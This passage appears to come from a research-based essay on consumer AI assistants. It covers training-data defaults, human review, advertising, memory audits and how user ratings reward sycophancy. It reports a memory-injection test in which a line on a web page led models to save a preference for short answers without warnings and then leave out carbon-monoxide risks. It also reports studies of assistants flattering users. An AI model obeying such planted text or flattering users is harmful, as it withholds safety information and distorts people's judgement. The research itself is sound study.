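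Human review is harder to avoid than training. All five companies in Christakis's audit reserved the right to let people read some chats, and users generally can't find out whether anyone has read theirs. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Christakis praises this frankness but says European law doesn't let a company escape its own duties by telling users to be careful. If a user deletes a Gemini chat that a reviewer has already read, Google still keeps a separate copy.

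Google and Anthropic detach chats from the user's account before review, but this protects users less when the chat itself contains names. Journalists who interviewed contractors reviewing Meta's chats identified at least one user from the material, according to King and colleagues. Christakis proposes that companies offer a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive topics, which would tightly limit who can read a chat.

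### Claude's switch in 2025

Anthropic used to train on a consumer's chat only if the consumer had opted in, sent the chat as feedback, or triggered the company's safety systems. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was "giving users the choice" to let it train on their chats. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up and, after 8 October, would have to answer it to keep using Claude.

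Other accounts describe the same change as a new default. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, compared the old and new privacy policies and found that consent had changed from opt-in to opt-out. Christakis agrees, as do King and colleagues.

The design of the pop-up explains the disagreement. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a less prominent training switch that was already on. Everyone eventually had to respond, as with an active choice, but anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training. This made it an opt-out for existing users, though a more visible one than ChatGPT's, which users may never see.

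The default for new users is less clear. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* confirms that the sign-up process shows them the setting, and Christakis lists it as on by default. Anthropic's help pages on training and retention describe what happens if a user allows training, but not whether the setting starts on. If it does, Ana could sign up in a hurry and leave it on without making a decision.

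The Decoder considers the pop-up unlawful in Europe, where a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent. This would be a strong objection if Anthropic relied on consent to train on Europeans' chats, but Anthropic might rely on legitimate interest instead. Every company in King and colleagues' sample that mentioned the GDPR gave legitimate interest as a ground for collecting data.

Anthropic said it made the change because real chats would make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would help its safety systems catch scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. It also lengthened storage from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified the longer storage by saying that models take 18 to 24 months to develop and that consistent data over longer periods makes them more predictable. The development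 time alone explains two years of storage better than five, though a company may want to use the same data for several models in a row.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. If Ana had discussed her divorce with Claude in 2024, that conversation would stay out of training unless she resumed it, perhaps to ask one more question. Her current setting would then apply.

### When refusing is costly or incomplete

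Google ties training to chat history. As of February 2026, turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting kept new chats out of training unless the user sent feedback, but it also stopped Gemini from saving them. With the setting off, Ana couldn't come back a week later to revise the letter to her landlord. Outside the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), she would also lose personalisation that depends on saved chats. Tying training to history isn't necessary, since ChatGPT users can turn off training and keep their history.

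Suppose Ana values her chat history at 10 and keeping her chats out of training at 6. She will leave the setting on because turning it off would lose the history. Someone who doesn't mind training will also leave it on, and Google can't tell from the setting alone which of them objects. In Goldin and Reck's model, losing the history is a real drawback of leaving the default, so Ana is right to stay with it. But Google created that drawback and could remove it. A regulator who treated it as fixed would conclude that the default suited Ana, although she would be better off with a separate switch for training.

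Even after a user has refused training, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button may allow a company to train on the entire conversation. Christakis counts two companies that may do this, OpenAI and xAI, the company behind Grok. Anthropic's help page describes a similar practice. When a user clicks either button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train its models after separating it from the user's identity.

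A company needs to see an answer to learn why a user disliked it, and a user who reports a bad answer may expect someone to look at it. But a user might spend an hour describing a medical problem, ask for a soup recipe at the end, and give the recipe a thumbs-up. The company may then train on the medical problem too, although the user rated only the recipe. Christakis recommends that feedback never override an earlier refusal or, failing that, that users see a clear warning first. A company could also offer to send only the answer that the user rated.

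Claude's settings tie training to retention. Ana, after her hour with an expert, didn't mind training but wanted the company to delete her chats after a month. Claude doesn't offer her that combination. If she allows training, Anthropic may keep a copy without her identity for up to five years. She can delete a chat herself before the five years are up, but this also keeps it out of future training. Christakis argues that how long a company stores chats shouldn't depend on whether the user allows training. Some link is unavoidable, because a company can't train on data it no longer has, but it could offer a shorter period and accept getting less use from the data.

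The difference between the 30-day and five-year retention periods is also easy to misunderstand. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised a 30-day retention period to people who refused training. Its 2026 help page mentions 30 days only as the time it takes to remove a user-deleted chat from its storage systems. Christakis notes that these periods don't affect users' access to their chats. So if Ana refuses training, she shouldn't assume that a chat she leaves in her history will disappear after a month.

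Even a refusal without these complications has limits. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning training off keeps new and stored chats out of future training runs, but doesn't affect runs that have already started or models already trained. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a chat, the company may still use it to improve those systems. This exception is easier to defend than the others, because people who use an assistant to plan fraud could otherwise withhold the most useful examples.

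### Advertising in ChatGPT

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he thought of advertising as a last resort. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. Christakis reports that the company lost close to $8 billion in 2025 and that about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users paid for a subscription.

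OpenAI explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads help pay for free and low-cost access. It promises to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers receive overall performance figures but not users' chats. If OpenAI keeps these promises, its ads should be much less persuasive than the sponsored recommendations in the book experiment, where the chatbot itself promoted the products. An audit of settings can't check whether ads influence the answers, because that requires comparing the answers that similar users get with and without advertising.

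In the American test, OpenAI personalised ads by default and could use past chats and stored memories to choose them. Ana can turn personalisation off, but according to OpenAI she will still see ads based on her current conversation. To avoid ads altogether, she must buy a more expensive plan or accept fewer free messages a day. The lower limit penalises refusal, much as the loss of chat history does in Gemini, though here the company gives up income when she refuses. Early advertisers reportedly paid $60 per thousand times an ad appeared. At that price, a user who saw five ads a day would bring in about $9 a month.

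Altman defends advertising as a way to serve people who can't afford a subscription. This is a good argument for having ads, but not for turning personalisation on by default. OpenAI can also earn money by showing an ad for running shoes beside a question about running shoes, without using what Ana wrote about her health last month. To justify that default, OpenAI would need to show how much extra income past chats produce and how much free access that income pays for.

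OpenAI has not used the same default everywhere. It didn't at first offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes ads based on the current request, the user's rough location and their device, with OpenAI asking before it personalises them further. If OpenAI published how many people agree when asked and how many leave personalisation on when it is the default, outsiders could estimate how much of the apparent acceptance comes from the default, after allowing for differences between countries.

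OpenAI's competitors have used its decision to run ads in their own marketing. Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign promising that Claude would stay free of ads, and Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* repeated the commitment in July 2026, though the company had earlier left itself room to reconsider if it explained why. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. By August, Axios was reporting that Google, Meta and OpenAI were exploring ways to advertise on their chatbots. Someone who chooses an assistant because it has no ads is relying on a policy that the company can change. Users who chose Claude because it didn't train on their chats discovered this in 2025.

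### The case for training by default

The companies mainly argue that training on real conversations makes assistants better. OpenAI says it makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Microsoft adds that varied conversations help Copilot serve people who speak regional languages or make local cultural references. If only volunteers contributed, the data might come mostly from enthusiasts and leave everyone else with a worse product.

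One person's chats make almost no difference to a model, so Ana gains almost nothing by contributing hers. She might refuse even though she would rather everybody contributed than nobody did. An opt-out default would then give most people an outcome they prefer.

King and colleagues want the law to require opt-in. They object that companies describe the benefits of sharing without the risks, and that OpenAI's label "Improve the model for everyone" makes people feel guilty about refusing. They also note that companies already exclude most business customers' chats, which weakens the claim that companies need everybody's data. However, consumers ask about different things, and their chats may teach a model something that business chats wouldn't.

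The largest assistants seem unlikely to run short of volunteers. If 1% of 800 million users agreed to share their chats for training, a company would have chats from eight million people. Bias in who volunteers is a more serious problem, but a company can correct some of it. If 10% of English speakers volunteered, but only 2% of the 100,000 people who use the assistant in Icelandic, the company would have 2,000 Icelandic volunteers and could give their chats five times the weight. Differences the company doesn't observe would be harder to correct for. For example, people with embarrassing medical questions may be the least likely to volunteer, even though better answers might help them most.

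The risk to an individual is also uncertain. Christakis describes a 2026 study in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce about 77% of the first Harry Potter book. But they could start from a known passage, and the book probably appears many times in the training data. Somebody looking for Ana's letter to her landlord would have neither advantage, and documented cases of chatbots repeating private chats to strangers seem to be rare. The stored copies of her chats may be a greater risk to her, because a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them. A company could therefore remove much of the risk by promptly deleting recent chats after training on them, and it would still keep much of the benefit.

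The argument from incentives is also stronger when whoever chooses the default has no stake in it. A public body might decide that everyone should contribute unless they object, as some countries do with organ donation, and set limits on storage and human review in return. AI companies chose this default themselves, and they profit from the better models.

Opt-in training is workable for at least some users. According to King and colleagues, Google would train on the chats of teenagers aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. A company that thinks an opt-in rule for adults wouldn't yield good enough data could train one model on volunteers' chats and another on everyone's, then publish how much worse the first one is.

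## Audits of what assistants remember

An audit of settings can show that memory is on, but not what an assistant has stored about Ana or how this changes the answers she gets. Researchers have studied what assistants store by collecting memory entries from real users, and how memory affects answers by changing what a model remembers and comparing its responses.

### How memory works

A language model doesn't retain anything between chats on its own. Memory is separate software that saves text about the user and adds some of it to the instructions the model receives in a later chat. If Ana once mentioned that she is vegetarian, the model may receive the line "User is vegetarian" along with her request for a recipe.

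An assistant may remember something because the user asked it to. Assistants also save entries unasked when a user mentions something that looks useful, and some retrieve details directly from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT moved from the first method towards the others. When memory launched in April 2024, ChatGPT saved entries during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on many past chats. In 2026 it built a new memory system around that process. The new system also updates old information, so a plan to visit Singapore in July is recorded as a past trip once July is over.

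### Entries nobody asked for

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to get their data from OpenAI and then donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them, about 32 each. To find out who had initiated each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found a request in only 84 messages, or 4%. Judging by this search, ChatGPT appears to have created the other 96% of entries without being asked, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a system that relied on strong cues.

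A keyword search can miss requests such as "From now on, call me Ana", which contains none of the words that Dash and colleagues list. Those words are English, and 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. In their study of health information in donated chats, Zaman and Hoque searched in four languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found no request for 95% of 7,051 entries. Both searches could miss the same kinds of requests, but even if they missed four for every one they found, users would have requested only about a fifth of the entries.

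OpenAI's help page said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, and the app sometimes displays a notice when it does, so saving without a request is not necessarily hidden from users. Zaman and Hoque found in their own tests that the notice didn't always appear.

Saving sensitive information without being asked is more serious, because OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to do so. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it labeled 7% of them, about 143, as containing special-category data, the GDPR's term for especially sensitive information such as health or religion. The search found only 84 requests to save anything, so if the labels are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved dozens of sensitive entries without being asked. But when two of the researchers checked 100 entries by hand, GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs only 74% of the time, so the 7%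 is approximate.

GPT-4o also found personal data in 28% of entries, which is probably too low, because the GDPR counts any information about an identifiable person as personal data and every entry belongs to somebody's account. Many entries are also personal in the everyday sense. About half recorded something about the user's mind, most often a wish or goal, but sometimes loneliness or a fear of failure.

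The participants were fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, so someone who uses ChatGPT once a week would probably have fewer entries. Like Zaman and Hoque's donors, they were also probably less worried about privacy than most people.

### How accurate the entries are

Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the entries as directly grounded in what users had said. This figure measures how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's messages or in earlier entries. The test is lenient because texts with different meanings can share words, and a mistaken entry can make a later one look well supported. When the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap fell to 63%.

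GPT-4o also compared the meaning of each entry with the user's history. It classified 77% as stated or paraphrased there, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the person liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have.

Accurate entries can still be unwelcome. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits, so a cough someone mentioned once becomes a "persistent dry cough" on her profile. This surely happens sometimes, but their figures don't support their broader claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk health information. They rated 3.6% of entries as a high or extreme privacy risk, the same share as of conversations. Symptoms made up 4% of the health-related entries, compared with 16%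 of the health-related conversations.

Their estimate that 41% of entries contained health information is also doubtful, because they gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which they reserved for text without personal health data. Most of the entries in the 41% were details like age, gender and occupation. Without these, the figure falls to about 16%, which fits the risk scores much better.

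Either study may be difficult to repeat. By September 2026, ChatGPT by default showed users a summary of its memory instead of separate entries, and Zaman and Hoque could no longer find the entries in the data that users can download.

### Five assistants compared

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what five assistants remembered about two invented people, each with about 83 personal details, such as a medical condition or a job promotion. The details were unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026, the researchers opened free accounts and worked the details into ordinary requests, without asking the assistants to remember anything. They deleted the chats but not the saved memory. They then checked the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail separately.

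| Assistant | Details found by any method | Shown on the memory page | Given in answer to the general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81% | 40% | 31% |
| Replika (a companion chatbot) | 59% | 39% | 42% |
| Copilot | 40% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude | 31% | 25% | 6% |

ChatGPT kept the most, but its memory page showed only half of what it had kept. Asking a general question revealed even less, while asking about the details one by one revealed 71% of them. Ana would therefore need to know which details to ask about to find out that ChatGPT had stored them. Claude's memory page showed most of what Claude had kept, so this gap isn't inevitable.

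Two invented people who mention 83 details in a few conversations are not typical users, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much an assistant would keep about Ana. Comparing the columns is more useful because they cover the same details on the same accounts.

Some of the hidden details may have been left over from the deleted chats. Jarin and colleagues later also deleted the saved memory and waited 48 hours. ChatGPT still revealed the detail in 27% of its answers to specific questions, Copilot in 24% and Replika in 13%, compared with less than 1% for Claude and none for Gemini. Companies may need more than 48 hours to clear deleted data from all their systems, and a test after a month or two could show whether they do. But a user who has deleted everything would reasonably expect the assistant to stop using the information at once.

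### How "keep it brief" can remove a warning

Ana would recognise her own medical history on a memory page, but she would find it harder to tell how an entry like "Prefers short, simple answers" affects an answer six months later.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested this with 100 everyday questions about matters such as health, money, law and safety. In one, a storm has cut off the power, and a user with an attached garage asks where to put a portable petrol generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to say that the generator must never run indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide, and should stand well away from doors and windows.

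When its memory held only the facts about the generator and garage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 333 words, beginning with a warning about the garage. With the added entry "Prefers short, simple answers", it wrote 23 words, recommending a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house but not mentioning carbon monoxide. In a third version, the model had earlier summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants, and had saved a note that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Its whole answer was "Under an eave or awning."

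Five models answered each question twice with each version of memory. Two other models checked whether the answers contained the two or three points that could protect the user or change their decision. The table shows how often an answer left out at least one of these points. A point counted as missing only if both checkers agreed it was.

| Model | Facts only | Facts plus "Prefers short, simple answers" |
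|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% |

With the brevity preference, between 78% and 96% of incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The planted line had a larger effect on the models it affected. Gemini and DeepSeek saved it every time, and then left out an important point in 93% and 84% of answers, respectively. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were unaffected.

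Twenty of the questions had no single right answer, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With only the facts in memory, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the brevity preference, Gemini did so in 38% of its answers and DeepSeek in 33%.

Across the models, answers written with an entry about the user in memory missed an important point 14 percentage points more often. Length explains most of this effect, as they missed one only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length. But someone who was tired of long emails hasn't agreed to go without a warning about carbon monoxide, even if people who ask for short answers accept that they will contain less. The warning "Outdoors, 20 feet from the house, never in the garage: the fumes can kill" is fourteen words long, so it fits in a short answer.

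Cahyono also told the models never to leave out such points, and to say so if they had left out any details. The models then disclosed nearly all the gaps, but still left out most of the missing information. They restored more of it when they first listed the essential points without seeing the user's profile, and then wrote the short answer.

The benchmark doesn't show that anyone would be harmed. When another model simulated the user and made a plan based on each answer, its plans were harmful or uninformed about equally often with and without the brevity preference, perhaps because it already had information about dangers like carbon monoxide that someone who has just bought her first generator may lack. The five models tested are also inexpensive, and better ones might leave out less. An AI model wrote the questions, and one person without expert knowledge of the subjects reviewed them.

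### Memory and sycophancy

Memory can also increase sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either nothing from the conversation, the full transcript, or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the answer the user's belief implied.

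On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6% of the time with the transcript and 18–41% of the time with the notes. The effect was much smaller for science and medicine, where the rate rose from about 1% to 3–4%.

The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. Suppose Ana says that it's fine to read her sister's diary, and the assistant disagrees. A transcript contains both sides, but a note may record only that Ana thinks it's fine. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's correction, switching on moral questions fell from 42% to 7% with Mem0, the memory system that had generally done worst. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of what both sides had said cut switching from 41% to 13%. Much of the problem therefore lies in how these systems take notes, which companies could fix without giving up memory. The notes also helped models correct many of their own mistakes when the user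 had been right.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, then condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. Models then gave advice on personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum thought the person asking had behaved badly. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing in 30% of its answers. The profiles raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The researchers wrote the profiles and told the models to personalise their answers, so memory in actual products may have a different effect.

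Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PersistBench* that the median model failed 97% of their tests for sycophancy caused by memory. But they built the tests by searching for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the result shows that nearly all the models they tested have this weakness, not how often a user would run into it.

### What users get in return

Memory is useful, especially for people who would otherwise have to explain a long illness or a complicated project in every chat. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks which flash equipment to buy for underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general guide to compatibility, but with the person's camera stored in memory, it names a particular product. OpenAI chose this example to show the feature at its best, but many people plausibly have similar experiences.

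People differ in how much control they want over an assistant's memory. In interviews with users of companion chatbots, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found that some felt more immersed when the chatbot remembered things by itself. One person wanted the chatbot to ask before using what it remembered, while others cared more about being able to inspect, correct or delete entries.

Users who like memory may still overestimate how much it helps them. Ana will notice when the assistant saves her from repeating herself or brings up something embarrassing, but she won't notice when it leaves out a warning, and she may mistake undeserved agreement for good advice. Her answers to a survey about her satisfaction with memory would therefore leave out some of its drawbacks.

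### Whether the power to delete is consent

Companies can reply that users can check and change what an assistant remembers. ChatGPT users can read and correct the memory summary. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, they can also see which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and edit or delete it. None of these audits measured how often people use these controls, but very few people open licence agreements or use advertising opt-outs, so most users probably don't check what ChatGPT remembers regularly.

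Checking a list of entries is much easier than reading a privacy policy. Ana could read 32 short entries in a few minutes, and she knows better than anyone whether she wants the assistant to remember her dispute with her landlord. If she reads the list and leaves that entry alone, that is fairly good evidence that she accepts it. But the assistant saved the entry under an opt-out default, so if she never opens the page, her silence is no better evidence of consent than it is for training.

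But she might have consented in advance. If the assistant explained clearly that it would save useful details unasked, and she turned memory on, it's reasonable to say she agreed to an entry about her diet. It's harder to say she agreed to one about her depression if the company had told her that it wouldn't save sensitive information unless asked. She also didn't necessarily agree to have her memories used to choose advertisements. And her agreement can't cover her landlord, who may appear in several entries and has no memory page to check.

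If a fair opportunity to understand is enough for consent, it may not matter that Ana never looks at the page, but it matters a lot whether the page is complete. If it shows only half of what ChatGPT has kept, she has no fair opportunity to object to the rest. Deleting an entry also doesn't undo its effect on earlier answers. Designs like the one in *What should AI forget?* (2026) instead try to keep unwanted information out of memory.

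Ana couldn't tell from even a complete list how the entries affect the assistant's answers. She would probably keep "Prefers short, simple answers" because it is accurate and looks harmless. If the assistant noted beside its answer about the generator that it had shortened the answer because of this preference, she could ask for the rest. But she would ask only if she suspected the rest was worth reading, so the assistant should include the warning whether or not she asks.

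## Usage data: do clicks and ratings show what users want?

Companies use ratings to train later models, so one user's ratings can change the answers everyone gets, while a memory entry changes only the answers she gets. If Ana gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up, she makes flattery slightly more likely for other users, though she may only have meant to say thanks.

### How a rating becomes a reward

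A company first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, then adjusts how it responds, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The company uses their choices to train a preference model, which scores answers. The assistant then writes new answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score well.

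The scores usually relate to people's choices through this formula:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If people choose answer A over answer B three times out of four, the preference model learns to score A about 1.1 points higher. The gap is the same whether they chose A because it was more accurate or because it agreed with them.

Companies also learn from people's ordinary use of the product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on a mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Before a launch, it gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use it.

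*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this approach to the economic theory of revealed preference, which works well only under certain conditions.

### When a choice reveals a preference

Suppose Ana prefers answer A to answer B. To conclude that A is better for her, a company has to assume that she knew what each answer offered and had a fairly stable idea of what she wanted, and that the assistant hadn't changed that idea in its own favour.

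Inattention undermines the first assumption most directly. Someone who rates a short answer about where to put a generator can't mark it down for leaving out the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning if she has never heard of it. A thumbs-up is even less informative than a comparison, because she sees only one answer and has to imagine the alternatives.

People may not already have a preference to report when a question is unfamiliar. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often form a view on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. A person in a hurry will consider fewer of them. Raters may also understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, a preference model that averages their ratings won't match what either meant.

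Ratings can mislead even when users pay close attention. If an assistant persuades Ana that she was right to shout at her sister, she may read its answer twice, agree with every word and rate it highly. Her rating then reflects how persuasive the answer was as well as how good it was.

Users' behaviour also depends on things unrelated to an answer's content. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) examined 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site for comparing chatbots, and found that people asked fewer follow-up questions when the first answer came slowly. The estimate was similar, though less precise, when based only on the delays other visitors experienced that day. A company that treated follow-up questions as a sign of quality would therefore partly be measuring how busy its servers were.

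### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a user who knows what she wants may do something else. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare her to a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of crisps. A host who takes this as a request for more will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

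Their model describes a person who goes through a series of items, such as videos, and has a reflective self and an impulsive self. It has four parameters:

- v is what each item is worth to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is what she could have gained by spending that time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
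- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive self carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, she gains v − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but the impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to her, and each still takes time worth W. So:

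average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the average benefit would be negative. The table shows what happens as the company makes its content steadily more moreish, with v fixed at 2, W at 1 and q at 0.75.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
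| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

A company that tests many versions and keeps the one people use most will settle on a p of 0.8, where its users get nothing out of their visits. Its usage data would look excellent until p went slightly above 0.8 and users suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to help its users, so in this model the harm comes from misreading what users want. A company that sells advertising has less reason to look for this mistake.

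More use can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q to 0.875, the user again goes through eight items, but now her benefit is 8. The average visit is equally long in both cases, so the company can't tell from visit length which kind of improvement it has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad, either. Suppose whatever makes content harder to put down also makes it more enjoyable, so v is 2 + p. The user's benefit then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A company that maximised use would raise p to about 0.88, where she gets through more than eleven items and her benefit is zero again.

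An assistant's "items" could be its turns in a conversation. Ending every answer with an intriguing offer to say more might raise p, while clearer explanations might raise v or q. A good assistant may also finish the job in one answer. With v at 6 and both q and p at 0, Ana would read a single answer and gain 5, more than in any row of the table, but a company that counted turns would conclude that the assistant had failed her.

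### The effort of correcting the system

Perhaps users can train the system by refusing to engage with what they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much foresight this takes. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive self decides for how long, and the system shows whatever it predicts will keep the user engaged longest.

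Suppose Ana spends an average of ten minutes on each tempting item she accepts and four on each useful one, and she always accepts the useful ones. If she accepts a tempting item with probability f, offering it yields 10f minutes on average. A system that maximizes her time will offer the useful item instead only if 10f is less than 4, so she has to turn down more than 60% of the tempting items. Each time she refuses one, she gives up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later.

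This is worth doing only if Ana plans far enough ahead. Shirali calls the minimum distance the "burden of alignment" and proves that users who look further ahead than this can steer the system towards what they value, while the system steers those who don't. It is harder for Ana to show that she is different if many other users really do prefer the tempting items.

A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, can reduce the burden considerably. Ana can use it to object without giving up the item, and the signal is credible because people who don't object have no reason to make the effort.

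Shirali's examples include a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Someone who turned to it in distress would find it hard to plan several conversations ahead. Shirali also assumes that the system can work out its users' strategies from its data. In practice it might not, and Ana could make all the right refusals and still see no change.

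### People prefer to hear that they are right

Experiments on sycophancy directly test whether people rate highly what is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 forum posts in which people described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they were. Eleven AI models, including GPT-4o, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, though newer models may do better.

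They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Compared with people who got a critical reply | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
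|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People who got the flattering replies also rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering AI more. They were also 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions, both in the real conflicts and in one of the experiments with imagined ones. A preference model trained on these ratings would learn to favour flattery.

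Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The evidence that flattery worsened participants' judgement is therefore stronger for the imagined conflicts, where a forum had judged them to be in the wrong, though a forum can be mistaken after hearing only one side. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because participants in trial runs often took neutral replies as agreement. So the higher ratings could mean that people like flattery or that they dislike criticism, but a company that trained an assistant on those ratings would get much the same result either way.

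### What people rate highly in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in actual use of Claude. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant confirming someone's belief that the government is following him, calling a user's partner a "narcissist", and writing every message in a courtship for the user to copy.

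AI models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level on a four-level scale. The most common severe problem was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

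Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because users give higher ratings when they talk about certain subjects, such as relationships.

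Ratings differed when a conversation contained signs that harm had actually happened. They were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and then saying "it wasn't me". They were still above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief. This is consistent with people being able to mark an assistant down only for harm they have noticed.

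These data can't show that users liked the disempowering parts. People chose whether to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Some of the conversations may also have done no harm.

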